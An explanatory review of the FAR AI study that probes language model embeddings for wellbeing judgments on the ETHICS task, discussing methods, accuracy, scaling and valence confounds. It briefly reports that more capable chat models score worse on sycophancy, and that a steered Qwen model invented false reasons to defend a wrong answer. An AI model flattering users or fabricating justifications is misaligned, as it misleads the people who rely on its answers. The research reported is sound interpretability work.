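# Reading human wellbeing judgments from language model embeddings

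## What did the study ask, and how does its probe work?

Language models learn from ordinary writing, much of which describes things going well or badly for people, such as a promotion, a burnt hand or a cancelled wedding. Nobody labels those passages as good or bad before training. The study asked whether a model still learns a usable representation of what is good or bad for people. This matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, because a system that already represents what people value may need less explicit teaching.

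A small team, mostly at the AI safety research organisation FAR AI, used existing language models to turn everyday scenarios into lists of numbers. They then tested whether a very simple calculation on those numbers could pick out the more pleasant scenario in a pair. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, one number per scenario was enough to get about 74% of the pairs right.

The experiments date from the winter of 2022–23, before OpenAI released GPT-4. They can't be much older, because they use text-embedding-ada-002, which OpenAI released on 15 December 2022 (*New and improved embedding model*, 2022). GPT-4 was further evidence that larger models do better on questions of this kind, so the team stopped work in the spring and wrote up their results. Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023) first described the work in a post dated 11 September 2023, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*.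 Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) followed with a paper in February 2024, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, which added Adam Gleave and Dan Hendrycks as authors and used fewer prompts.

Earlier researchers had also looked for meaningful directions in a model's numbers. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a gender direction in word embeddings in 2016, and Schramowski and colleagues found what they called a "moral dimension" in BERT, an early Google language model, in 2021. In 2022, Burns and colleagues looked, without using labels, for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. The team chose principal component analysis, a much older statistical technique, because Emmons had argued that it does about as well as the method Burns and colleagues used.

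### The scenario pairs

The scenarios come from ETHICS, a dataset that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. It contains more than 130,000 examples across justice, duties, virtues, commonsense morality and utilitarianism, the theory that well-being is the only thing that matters in itself. For the utilitarian part, they asked about pleasantness rather than well-being because they thought pleasure and pain influence a person's well-being especially strongly, though that substitution is open to dispute.

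Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the scenarios and ranked them from most to least pleasant for the person in the scenario. Because tastes differ, they were instructed to rank from the viewpoint of a typical person in the US. Seven other workers then re-ranked each neighbouring pair in a set, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept the set only if a majority agreed with every comparison in it. This is less strict than the four-out-of-five agreement they required for justice, duties and commonsense morality, and many people might still reverse some of the remaining labels.

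In one pair, scenario S reads "I bought a new toothbrush. The bristles felt soft." Scenario T opens with the same sentence, but the bristles hurt the buyer's gums, so S is more pleasant. Hendrycks and colleagues collected some sets like this, with identical first sentences, so that a model could not sort those scenarios by topic alone.

The researchers asked workers to compare scenarios instead of rating them, partly because a coarse numerical scale would not reliably separate scenarios of similar pleasantness. They also chose comparisons because they wanted models to learn a utility function, which gives each scenario a number, with higher numbers for better scenarios. These numbers have no natural units or zero point. Doubling all of them or adding ten to each preserves their order, which is what the workers' judgments can be used to check.

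The task has 13,738 training pairs, 4,808 test pairs and 4,272 hard test pairs. To build the Hard Test set, Hendrycks and colleagues trained two small language models on four fifths of the candidate examples, measured their errors on the remaining fifth, and repeated this five times with different divisions. They put the examples with the largest average errors into the Hard Test set. This procedure, called adversarial filtration, removes pairs that a model can solve from superficial cues such as a gloomy word. FAR AI's team fitted everything on the training pairs and reported accuracy on the ordinary test pairs.

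### From a sentence to a few numbers

The procedure starts by inserting the scenario into a prompt template, which is a fixed wording. Freire and colleagues used five templates. One is the scenario alone, another asks how pleasant the scenario is, and a third begins "Consider the instantaneous pleasantness of". The last two place the scenario before an unfinished comparison, either "is better than" or "is more pleasant than".

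A language model then converts the prompted text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. The team tried fourteen models from four families: Microsoft's DeBERTa, Sentence Transformers, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Cohere. Their embeddings range from 384 to 4,096 numbers, and those from text-embedding-ada-002 have 1,536.

Freire and colleagues describe the embedding as the model's last-layer activations at the first token (a token is a word or piece of a word). That makes sense for DeBERTa, which is bidirectional, meaning that every position draws on the whole text, but it almost certainly does not describe the OpenAI models. In a GPT-style model, each position draws only on what precedes it, so the first token would carry almost no information about the scenario. Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Text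 and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* that OpenAI's embedding models add a marker at the end of the text and take the last layer's state there.

The phrase "trained on text alone" also needs qualifying. Neelakantan and colleagues began with GPT models that had already learned to predict text, then trained them further to give similar embeddings to neighbouring passages from the internet and dissimilar ones to unrelated passages. Neither stage used wellbeing labels. But neighbouring passages often share a mood as well as a subject, so the second stage may have made emotional tone more prominent in the embeddings than next-word prediction would have.

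The team then normalised each position in the list, shifting and rescaling its values so that they had an average of zero and a variance of one over the training data. Without this step, positions with large raw values would dominate the later steps.

Principal component analysis (PCA) then shortens the list. It treats each embedding as a point in a space with 1,536 dimensions and finds the direction along which the points vary most, called the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. A scenario's position along one of these directions is its score on that component, and the team kept between 1 and 300 scores per scenario. Because PCA uses no labels, the main variation it finds could easily be in subject matter or sentence length, so it would be notable if the very first component tracked pleasantness.

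The last step, logistic regression, does use labels. It multiplies each component score by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability. A simple classifier like this is called a linear probe when it is applied to the frozen output of a neural network. According to the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), the approach goes back at least to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on word embeddings to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The term "linear classifier probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Researchers still use much the same technique. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) also applies logistic regression to a language model's hidden states, but it penalizes large weights, whereas the wellbeing study uses PCA.

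The results of a simple probe are easier to interpret. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a complicated classifier may compute the property from incidental features, in which case its success reveals little about the model under study. Even a successful linear probe shows only that the information is present in the embedding. Testing whether the model uses that information takes a different kind of experiment.

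### Single and paired mode

The probe has to compare two scenarios, and Freire and colleagues tried two ways of arranging this. Write h(S) for the embedding of scenario S once it sits in the template, and let P stand for normalisation followed by PCA. The input to the logistic regression, φ(S,T), is then:

Single mode: φ(S,T) = P(h(S)) − P(h(T))

Paired mode: φ(S,T) = P(h(S) − h(T))

Single mode runs PCA on the embeddings of individual scenarios and subtracts afterwards. Paired mode subtracts first and runs PCA on the differences. The team expected paired mode to do better because, intuitively, people find it easier to compare two situations than to judge one alone.

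The two modes are closer than they look. Normalisation and PCA together amount to subtracting an average, m, and multiplying by a fixed matrix, A, which handles both the rescaling and the projection onto the chosen components. In single mode the average cancels:

φ(S,T) = A(h(S) − m) − A(h(T) − m) = A(h(S) − h(T))

In paired mode the average and the matrix come from the differences, so they need their own symbols, m′ and A′:

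φ(S,T) = A′(h(S) − h(T) − m′) = A′(h(S) − h(T)) − A′m′

Both modes therefore apply a linear calculation to the difference between the two embeddings. They vary in how they scale this difference, in the constant A′m′, and in which directions PCA keeps. The constant hardly matters if scenarios are ordered randomly within pairs, because the average difference is then close to zero.

The choice of directions matters more. Single-mode PCA finds the main ways scenarios vary across the whole dataset, including whether they concern food, school or pets, while paired-mode PCA finds only the ways the two members of a pair differ. For the toothbrush pair, subtraction removes much of what the embeddings share about buying a toothbrush and leaves mainly the contrast between soft bristles and sore gums. Paired mode's advantage should shrink as more components are kept, because keeping all of them would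 give the regression the same information in both modes.

The algebra also weakens the analogy with human comparison. With a one-scenario template, the language model processes S and T separately in both modes. The 2023 post included two templates that contain both scenarios, such as one stating that S is more pleasant than T. For those, Freire and colleagues embedded the statement in both orders and subtracted one embedding from the other. The paper leaves these templates out.

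### The probe as a utility function

Logistic regression turns φ(S,T) into a probability that S is the more pleasant scenario:

Pr(S is more pleasant) = sigmoid(w · φ(S,T) + b)

Here w is the vector of weights, b is an offset, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Let U(S) = w · A h(S), a single number that depends only on S. In single mode, the quantity inside the sigmoid is then U(S) − U(T) + b. Paired mode has the same form, with A′ in place of A and the constant absorbed into b.

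The fitted probe contains a utility function, since it scores each scenario separately and compares the scores. It also includes an offset, b, that favours whichever scenario comes first, so swapping S and T yields consistent probabilities only if b is zero. Randomly ordering the scenarios should keep b small. If b is zero, the probe cannot prefer S to T, T to a third scenario, and that third scenario to S. The post's two-scenario templates could produce such a cycle because they don't score each scenario separately.

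Suppose, for example, that the probe uses one component, on which S scores 1.4 and T scores −0.6, and that the fitted weight is 0.8 with no offset. Then U(S) is 1.12 and U(T) is −0.48. The difference is 1.6, and sigmoid(1.6) is about 0.83, so the probe gives S an 83% chance of being the more pleasant. With a weight of 0.08, the probability would be only about 54%, but the probe would still pick S, and accuracy depends only on which one it picks.

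Hendrycks and colleagues used nearly the same formula when they trained language models directly on the task. For a pair in which people prefer s1 to s2, their training loss is −log sigmoid(U(s1) − U(s2)), which is what logistic regression minimises when the offset is zero. In the invented example, the loss is about 0.18 if people prefer S and about 1.78 if they prefer T. Their fine-tuning changed the language model itself, whereas the FAR AI team left the model as it was and fitted only the weights and offset of the final regression.

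### Where supervision enters

The method still uses a good deal of human guidance, most obviously the labels in the regression. Prompt wording is another source, since a template that mentions pleasantness may push the embedding towards it, although the bare-scenario template avoids this. Paired mode adds information about which scenarios belong together.

The choice of dataset is a less obvious form of supervision, as Freire and colleagues acknowledge. PCA finds whatever varies most in its data, and crowdworkers wrote these scenarios to differ in pleasantness, often while holding the rest of the situation fixed. The leading component of a collection of tax forms or football reports would probably be something else.

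With a single component, the labels contribute very little. PCA finds an axis but does not identify which end is pleasant, so the regression learns the sign from the labels. It also learns a threshold, the point at which the verdict flips from T to S. The size of the weight changes the stated confidence, as in the example, but has no separate effect on accuracy. At 300 components, the most in the reported results, the labels set 300 weights and an offset. A high score there shows that the embedding contains the information in linear form, but the labels, not PCA, have picked out the direction.

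## How accurate is the probe, and does accuracy rise with model size?

Freire and colleagues identified the more pleasant scenario in 73.9% of the test pairs using only the first principal component of text-embedding-ada-002, with the bare scenario as the prompt. Their best result overall was 81.84%, using 300 components. The table compares both figures with the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published with the dataset. It also includes the score for GPT-4, which Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023) prompted directly for answers in *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset*.

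| Method | Test (%) | Hard Test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Word averaging | 67.9 | 42.6 |
| GPT-3, few-shot | 73.7 | 64.8 |
| Probe, 1 component | 73.9 | not reported |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 74.6 | 49.1 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 79.5 | 62.9 |
| Probe, 300 components | 81.84 | not reported |
| ALBERT-xxlarge, fine-tuned | 81.9 | 67.4 |
| GPT-4, prompted | not reported | 88 (100 pairs only) |

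Hendrycks and colleagues took three language models from 2018 and 2019, BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and ALBERT-xxlarge, and trained them further on the labelled pairs. For few-shot GPT-3, they put five made-up ratings in the prompt and asked the model to rate each new scenario from 1 to 10.

Freire and colleagues were surprised that one component came so close to BERT-large. The gap of 0.7 points is smaller than the margin of error, which is about 1.2 points either way for a score near 74% on 4,808 test pairs. The result is also striking because BERT-large had all 13,738 training pairs to learn from, while the one-component probe uses them only to set a direction and a threshold. But the probed model dates from December 2022 and BERT-large from 2018, so the comparison partly reflects four years of progress in language models. Fine-tuning and probing the same model would separate that progress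 from the effect of the method, and Freire and colleagues suggest experiments of this kind as future work.

The 73.9% is also a selected result. Fourteen models, five templates and two modes make 140 combinations at each number of components, and some did far worse. With one component, DeBERTa did only slightly better than guessing. Picking a high score from so many inflates it slightly, but not nearly enough to turn chance accuracy of 50% into 74%. The baseline scores are also selected, since Hendrycks and colleagues reported each model's best run.

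Word averaging replaces each word with a fixed list of 100 numbers, averages the lists, and fits a linear function to the labels. It ignores word order, so "the dog bit me" and "me bit the dog" get the same score, yet it still reaches 67.9% accuracy. Guessing would give 50%, and word averaging's gain over guessing is three quarters of the one-component probe's gain. Much of the ordinary test can evidently be solved from which words appear.

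In the probe's favour, word averaging needed the labels to set 100 weights. A fairer control would run PCA on the averaged word vectors and keep one component. Freire and colleagues don't report that test, so it's hard to say how much of the 73.9% depends on a modern language model.

### The missing Hard Test results

The study reports no Hard Test results, which is its most serious omission about accuracy. BERT-large falls to 49.1% on that set, and word averaging to 42.6%, which is worse than guessing.

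The filtering used to build the Hard Test set can push a model's score below 50%, the level expected from guessing between two options. Hendrycks and colleagues reserved this set for the pairs with the largest errors, and a model's error is largest when it is confident and wrong. Suppose a cue such as gloomy wording points to the right answer in 75 of 100 pairs and to the wrong one in 25. The 40 hardest pairs would include all 25 on which the cue misleads and only 15 on which it helps, so a model that relies on the cue would score 37.5% on them.

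The same procedure makes the ordinary test easier, because Hendrycks and colleagues drew it from the pairs left after removing the hardest ones. In the invented example, the cue would be right on all 60 remaining pairs. Real filtering is much less clean, but superficial cues probably work better on the ordinary test than on an unfiltered sample. This would inflate every score in the middle column, including both of the probe's.

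Few-shot GPT-3's results show how much the missing figures could matter. It trails BERT-large by 0.9 points on the ordinary test but beats it by 15.7 on the Hard Test set, probably because it never trained on the labelled pairs and so couldn't learn cues specific to this dataset. The one-component probe also uses the labels very little, so its accuracy might hold up on the Hard Test set too. But if the first component mostly tracks cheerful and gloomy words, the probe's score could drop to the level of word averaging, more than 20 points lower.

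Freire and colleagues compare their own 81.84% with GPT-4's 88% without mentioning that GPT-4's score comes from the Hard Test set, where ALBERT-xxlarge scores only 67.4%. GPT-4's lead is therefore probably much larger than six points. But Rodionov and colleagues tested GPT-4 on only 100 pairs to save money, which leaves a plausible range of about 80% to 93%. They also gave it both scenarios at once and asked for an explanation before the answer, whereas the probe scores each scenario separately. And they assume that ETHICS, a public dataset, was not in GPT-4's training data.

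### Where the post and the paper disagree

The study's two write-ups differ on three findings, including which mode gave the best one-component result. In the 2023 post, Freire and colleagues report a best of 73.7% in paired mode and 68.4% in single mode, which they took as confirmation that comparing scenarios is easier than judging them alone. In the 2024 paper, the 73.9% comes from single mode.

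The change in prompts can't explain this. Single mode never used the two templates that the paper drops, so both single-mode figures come from the same five templates and fourteen models. Something else in the calculation must have changed, but Freire and colleagues don't say what. By 2024 they had only low confidence in paired mode's advantage, which was small and varied between model families. This weaker claim is easier to reconcile with the algebra of the two modes.

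The post and the paper may seem to disagree about prompts only because they report results differently. The post finds a "substantial effect" of prompt format, with templates that help one model and hurt another, while the paper finds that most templates perform similarly. The post shows DeBERTa and the OpenAI model separately, with ten components, whereas the paper pools results across models and sizes. Pooling hides much of a template's effect if the template helps some models and hurts others.

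Freire and colleagues wrote in 2023 that performance levels off somewhere between 10 and 50 components and that using more than 100 doesn't help. Their best result in 2024 uses 300, but they repeat in that paper that 10 to 50 are often enough to match the best earlier results, so the extra components probably add little.

### What happens as models grow

The study covers four sizes of DeBERTa, three of Sentence Transformers, four OpenAI models and three from Cohere. With 300 components, accuracy never falls as models get larger within a family. This is unlikely to be chance. If size made no difference, accuracy would follow the order of size one time in six in a family of three models and one time in 24 in a family of four, so it would do so in all four families about one time in 20,000.

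Three or four sizes per family are too few to show the shape of the trend, which Freire and colleagues leave to future work. The OpenAI series also combines three text-similarity models from one generation with text-embedding-ada-002, a later product that replaced them and differs from them in more than size.

With one principal component, accuracy can fall as models grow, as it does for DeBERTa. With ten, Freire and colleagues found that DeBERTa's accuracy rose and then fell with model size, and they suggested that the largest model might be overfitting. That seems unlikely, because the regression has ten weights and 13,738 training pairs whatever the size of the language model, and PCA doesn't use the labels, so it can't overfit them. A simpler explanation is that the largest DeBERTa's ten main components are less related to pleasantness.

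Freire and colleagues consider the 300-component trend more representative because accuracy varies less between prompts when they keep more components. This is reasonable, since a trend that changes a lot with the prompt's wording is weak evidence about the effect of model size, especially when the scores are close to chance, as DeBERTa's are.

The 300-component score measures whether a probe trained on the labels can find information about pleasantness in the embeddings, while the one-component score measures whether pleasantness is the main way the embeddings vary. A larger model could easily have a higher 300-component score and a lower one-component score, because it also represents more about everything else. The 300-component trend is good evidence that larger models hold more usable information about pleasantness, particularly as 300 components are most of a 384-number embedding but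 only 7% of a 4,096-number one. But it doesn't support the one-component trend, because it doesn't show that pleasantness becomes more prominent with size.

Accuracy depends on more than parameter count. In the results from Hendrycks and colleagues, test accuracy rises from 73.4% with BERT-base to 74.6% with BERT-large. RoBERTa-large, which has the same architecture as BERT-large but about ten times the training data, scores 79.5%.

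### Is pretraining alone responsible?

In the post, Freire and colleagues conclude that language models develop representations of human utility "purely from self-supervised learning", meaning from text without human labels. In the paper, they say more cautiously that the result "suggests" pretraining conveys some understanding of wellbeing. Even this is doubtful for their main example, because OpenAI trained its embedding models in a second stage on neighbouring passages. The post's wording may still be literally true, but that stage goes well beyond learning to predict the next word.

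The Sentence Transformers models had similar further training. Freire and colleagues cite Reimers and Gurevych's Sentence-BERT for this family, a method that trains linked copies of BERT to place similar sentences close together. Cohere probably also trained its models further, since it offered them specifically for producing embeddings, but Freire and colleagues cite only a documentation page and don't describe the training.

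DeBERTa appears to be the exception. The version in the study learned mainly by detecting words that another model had swapped into a text, and there is no sign that Microsoft then trained it to give similar texts similar embeddings. It is also the family on which the probe does little better than guessing when it has few components.

This fits the suspicion that embedding-specific training makes pleasantness so prominent, but one model family is weak evidence. DeBERTa also differs from the others in architecture and in its original training task. That training didn't require its first-token activations to summarise the whole text, so the probe may have been reading the wrong activations. DeBERTa can learn the wellbeing judgment task, since Rodionov and colleagues list a fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 at 73.6%, against 67% for ALBERT-xxlarge.

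Later work on base models, which have only been pretrained, gives better evidence for the role of pretraining. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained logistic regression probes on the hidden states of six models. For the one base model, Gemma-3-4B-Base, accuracy was between 80% and 90% across the five ETHICS tasks and was lowest on utilitarianism. Their probe's task was easier in one respect, because both scenarios were in the same prompt. Its predictions also often changed when they paraphrased a scenario, so some of that accuracy comes from surface wording.

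*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) used base models and no human labels. Its method searches for a set of answers in which the model can predict each answer from the others and there are no contradictions, such as ranking A above B and B above A. On a sample of 1,024 utilitarianism examples, the method raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 76% to 82%, so a large model can evidently reach that level with pretraining alone.

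However, neither study examined the first principal component. Pretraining may well supply the information, while embedding-specific training moves it into that component. Running the same probe on a GPT-3 model before and after its embedding training would test this directly, but Freire and colleagues tested only the finished embedding models.

### Newer and larger models

There appear to be no published results for newer embedding models on this task. The evidence since 2023 comes from chat and base models, and it is mixed on whether accuracy rises with model size.

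Larger models sometimes score much higher. Alizadeh and colleagues got 82% from Llama-3.1-70B but only 60% from the 8B version with the same method. On the utilitarianism part of *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart to ETHICS, GPT-4o scores 93.4% and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 59.7%, each with eight examples in the prompt.

Scores rise sharply with model size in some families and barely change in others. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025, since updated with models from 2026) prompted 13 open-weight models to choose between the two scenarios on moral grounds. In English, Qwen3.5 scores 0.54 with 2 billion parameters, 0.94 with 4 billion and 0.99 with 9 billion. Llama models score 0.87 at 3 billion, 0.90 at 8 billion and 0.88 at 70 billion. These are weighted F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, so they aren't directly comparable with the accuracies above.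 Some are also suspiciously low. Llama-3.3-70B scores 0.16 in Russian, far below what guessing would give on a balanced two-way choice, which suggests a problem with the answer format or the scoring.

Probe accuracy rises less with model size than prompting accuracy does. Xu and colleagues found that probe accuracy on utilitarianism levelled off at 84% in Llama-3.3-70B, within the 80% to 90% range of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma base model, while accuracy on virtue ethics reached 95%. An unsupervised probe by Zou and colleagues in 2023 stayed at 79% to 80% accuracy from the 7-billion to the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model. Emmons thinks scale helps, and the prompting results partly support him, but linear probes seem to gain little accuracy on this task once models have a few billion parameters.

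Where accuracy does rise with model size, the rise may reflect general ability more than anything specific to wellbeing. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. They ran PCA on the scores of 26 chat models on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and used the first component as a measure of overall capability. ETHICS scores had a rank correlation of 82.2% with this measure and 81.6% with the computing power used in training. The capability tests had an average correlation of only 67.5% with one another. Hendrycks co-wrote this study, ETHICS and the wellbeing paper.

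Ren and colleagues give these correlations for ETHICS as a whole, so the utilitarianism task might behave differently. If it doesn't, we would expect accuracy to rise as models get better at reading in general. The pattern also doesn't extend to how models behave. Ren and colleagues found that more capable chat models did worse on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat back whatever answer the user prefers, with a correlation of −66.8%.

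## Does the probe find wellbeing, or only a general sense of good and bad?

Freire and colleagues say their probe recovers human wellbeing, but a probe could get most of these pairs right by tracking any of three things: how well the person's life is going, how pleasant the moment is, or valence, meaning how positive or negative something is in any sense. The three usually go together. For example, a soft toothbrush is better for its owner than one that hurts, it feels better, and "soft" is a nicer word than "hurt".

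Wellbeing and valence, the general sense of good and bad, can easily differ. Having an infected tooth out is unpleasant but good for you. "My rival's speech was brilliant" is a positive sentence about something the speaker wishes hadn't happened. A probe that tracks valence would do badly on examples like these but well on examples where valence and wellbeing agree, so a test made up of the latter wouldn't reveal the problem.

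### What the labels measure

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three groups. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure rather than pain. Desire-satisfaction theorists think it goes well to the extent that the person living it gets what they want, whether or not it feels good. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as friendship, knowledge and health, are good for people even if they neither enjoy nor want them.

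The ETHICS task fits a narrow version of hedonism. Hedonists normally count pleasure over a whole life, but the crowdworkers ranked short scenarios by how pleasant each one was. A scenario about the first week without cigarettes would probably rank low, though all three theories could count giving up smoking as good for the person.

Some labels do seem to reflect more than how a person feels in the moment. In one pair that Freire and colleagues quote, someone eats an apple that looked tasty and sweet but turns out to be sour. The other scenario is worded the same, except that the person eats a Tide Pod, a capsule of laundry detergent. Workers preferred the apple, presumably because detergent is poisonous. Counting cheerful and gloomy words wouldn't help with this pair, so the task must require some knowledge of what harms people. Freire and colleagues don't report how many pairs are like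 this, or how well the probe does on them.

A commenter on the 2023 post by Freire and colleagues objected that ETHICS has little to do with human values, calling it "random questions with answers categorized by simplistic moral systems". On this view, finding a direction that matches its labels is about as relevant to alignment as finding one for how much something resembles a chair. One of the team replied that they had set out to answer an empirical question, whether models represent even simple hedonic preferences.

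The objection goes too far, because the utilitarian labels came from people's rankings, not from a moral system, and almost everyone cares about pleasure and pain. But it's right that the task leaves out most of what people value, as Freire and colleagues largely concede. They call ETHICS a "narrowed, crowdsourced view" of ethics, and note that a single scale may miss long-term effects and the variety of emotional responses. They add that the workers' mostly American, English-speaking outlook limits how widely the results apply. They still use "wellbeing" in the title, though "pleasantness" would have been more accurate.

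### Reading a direction and steering with it

Steering can test whether a model uses the information a probe finds. Researchers add a direction to the model's activations while it runs and check whether its output changes. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), again including Hendrycks, used both probing and steering on the ETHICS utilitarianism task with Llama-2-Chat-13B, a chat model from Meta.

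The researchers put each scenario in a prompt asking the model about the amount of a concept such as happiness, took the activations at the last token, and ran PCA on the differences between scenarios' activations. The first component, found without labels, reached 81.0% accuracy. Accuracy fell greatly without the prompt, whereas text-embedding-ada-002 did well without one. Pleasantness seems to be less prominent in a chat model until the prompt asks about it.

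They compared five ways of finding a direction. Besides PCA, they tried logistic regression, the difference between the average activations of better and worse scenarios, the difference between two clusters found without labels, and the difference between the tokens "Love" and "Hate". They put each direction through three tests:

- **Correlation:** how accurately does the direction sort the test pairs?
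- **Manipulation:** does adding or subtracting it change what the model writes? They cut 250 scenarios off halfway and had the model continue them.
- **Termination:** does accuracy fall after they remove the direction from the activations?

Logistic regression found the most accurate direction, but steering with it had little or no effect on the text. PCA, clustering and the difference in averages did well on all three tests, and the difference in averages did best.

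A direction that classifies activations well can easily be a poor one for changing the model's behavior. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, x = u + n and y = n/10, where u is pleasantness and n is something irrelevant, such as how formal the writing is. The ideal classifier computes x − 10y, which cancels n and leaves u. Its direction is (1, −10), which lies almost entirely along y. But pleasant and unpleasant scenarios differ on average only in x. If later layers get pleasantness from x, a push along the classifier's direction would have little effect, while a push of the same size along x would work.

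The wellbeing study's 73.9% accuracy comes from a PCA direction, and its 81.84% comes from logistic regression on 300 components. If the Llama result carries over, a model is more likely to use the PCA direction than the regression direction, even though the PCA direction is less accurate. But this can't be tested by steering text-embedding-ada-002, because it doesn't generate text.

The steering result also doesn't establish that the direction represents wellbeing. Zou and colleagues judged the continuations by checking whether a sentiment model scored the positively steered text above the negatively steered text. A direction that only made the writing more cheerful would pass this test. The "Love" minus "Hate" direction did well at both reading and steering, although it came from two words and no scenarios. Removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy, so the model must have other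 information it can use for the task. But two words give only a rough estimate of valence, so much of the valence information may have survived the removal.

Zou and colleagues also tested whether Llama's utility readings behave like a quantity. Risk is the average size of a possible loss, so they had another model write five likely consequences of an action. They then read the utility and probability of each consequence from Llama and combined them into a risk score. This score rose roughly in line with the risk they read directly from Llama, especially in the earlier layers. That is encouraging, but valence could produce the same pattern, since risky actions tend to have bad consequences.

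### One axis for "good" and "true"

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) found a leading component much broader than wellbeing. They studied eight chat models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They asked it whether it supported statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and ran PCA on its activations from just before it answered. The first component explained 26.3% of the variance and correlated at 0.892 with the model's answers. No other component's correlation reached 0.3.

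The researchers then found the first component for two other tasks, classifying words as positive or negative and judging whether statements such as "'a' comes before 'b'" were right. The words' scores on the opinion axis and the word-valence axis correlated at 0.964, and the alphabet statements' scores on the opinion axis and the truth axis correlated at 0.995. Lu and colleagues call the shared dimension the valence-assent axis because it seems to combine what the model rates as good with what it classifies as true.

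These correlations overstate how similar the axes are. If a model's activations fall into two tight clusters, one for "right" and one for "wrong", any two directions that separate the clusters will give highly correlated scores. The similarity between the directions themselves is lower, at 0.556 for valence and 0.640 for truth, where 1 means identical. That's still a lot of overlap, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a similarity close to zero.

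Steering along the opinion axis made Qwen rate news headlines as more positive. It also made the model favour "correct" over "incorrect" in a choice with no context, but had no significant effect on a choice between "apple" and "banana". When Lu and colleagues steered the model against the truth, it sometimes invented reasons to support the false answer. For example, it defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet by asserting that "i" comes before "h".

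So a first component can be a general axis of approval, and can affect judgments about different subjects. But Lu and colleagues recorded activations just before a chat model gave its verdict, so the axis partly reflects the answer the model is about to give. In the smallest Qwen model they tested, the axis predicted the model's own answers to the alphabet questions almost perfectly, but predicted the correct answers much less well. Text-embedding-ada-002 has no question to answer when it receives only a scenario, so assent can't easily explain the 73.9% result, though a general sense of good and bad still could.

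### Good deeds and good grammar

The most relevant evidence comes from embedding models. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether language models distinguish between different kinds of good. They wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd, then made four versions of each with more and more grammatical errors. People rated the 68 sentences for morality and grammar, and the two sets of ratings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.05).

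Cho and colleagues then used text-embedding-3-large, a later OpenAI embedding model than the one in the wellbeing study. They built a moral direction by subtracting the embeddings of phrases like "morally wrong" from those of phrases like "morally virtuous", and built a grammar direction in the same way. The two directions had a correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.04 between either of them and a control attribute, physical movement. The sentences' scores on the two directions had a correlation of 0.80. Scores on the grammar direction correlated more strongly with people's moral ratings (r = 0.68) than with their grammar ratings (r = 0.14).

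Some chat models show the same confusion in their answers. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5-7B gave "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" a grammar score of −3.77, although the sentence is grammatical. A sentence about using "my retirement saving" to fund clean water got 9.29, despite the missing "s". When Cho and colleagues reversed the moral component of the model's middle-layer activations, its grammar ratings became more accurate, which suggests that the overlap was causing the mistakes. Large closed models didn't make these mistakes.

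Moral and economic value were almost uncorrelated in the OpenAI embeddings (−0.06), probably because "virtuous" and "well written" are both praise, while "expensive" is as often a complaint. If so, the moral and grammar directions share approval rather than an abstract notion of value. The relationship is less consistent in chat models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between moral and economic scores was 0.37 in an early layer and −0.80 in a middle one.

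Leshinskaya and Aleksandr Chakroff had already studied something closer to wellbeing than grammar. *Value as Semantic Embedding*, their 2023 workshop paper, compared moral value with hedonic value, meaning how good something is for oneself, in OpenAI embeddings. They could separate both from an unrelated attribute, but not properly from each other. "Winning the lottery" scored as morally good and "losing my wallet" as morally bad. A wellbeing direction may well have the reverse problem and respond to wrongdoing that leaves the narrator no worse off.

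### Evidence for finer distinctions

Other findings count against the idea that language models have only one scale of good and bad. Moral foundations theory traces moral judgment to a few distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate linear probe for each concern on three base models. The six probe directions had an average similarity of only 0.26, whereas a single moral detector would have made them nearly identical. The average was 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts, so the moral directions are distinct but have something in common.

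This is good evidence that models distinguish betrayal from unfairness. It's weaker evidence about valence, because the probes separate moral sentences from neutral ones rather than good acts from bad ones. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that what the probes have in common might be general emotional charge. Each probe also had only 64 training examples to fit 2,049 parameters, so the directions are noisy and may look more distinct than they are.

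Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, used people's judgments to sort everyday actions into ten categories, with separate categories for good and bad, such as care and harm. They then averaged each model's activations for the clearest examples in each category. If one good-bad axis dominated, the averages for care and harm would point in opposite directions. They didn't in 18 of the 23 models, perhaps because caring and harmful acts often involve the same subjects, such as illness and injury. The averages for sanctity and degradation did point in opposite directions in all 23 models.

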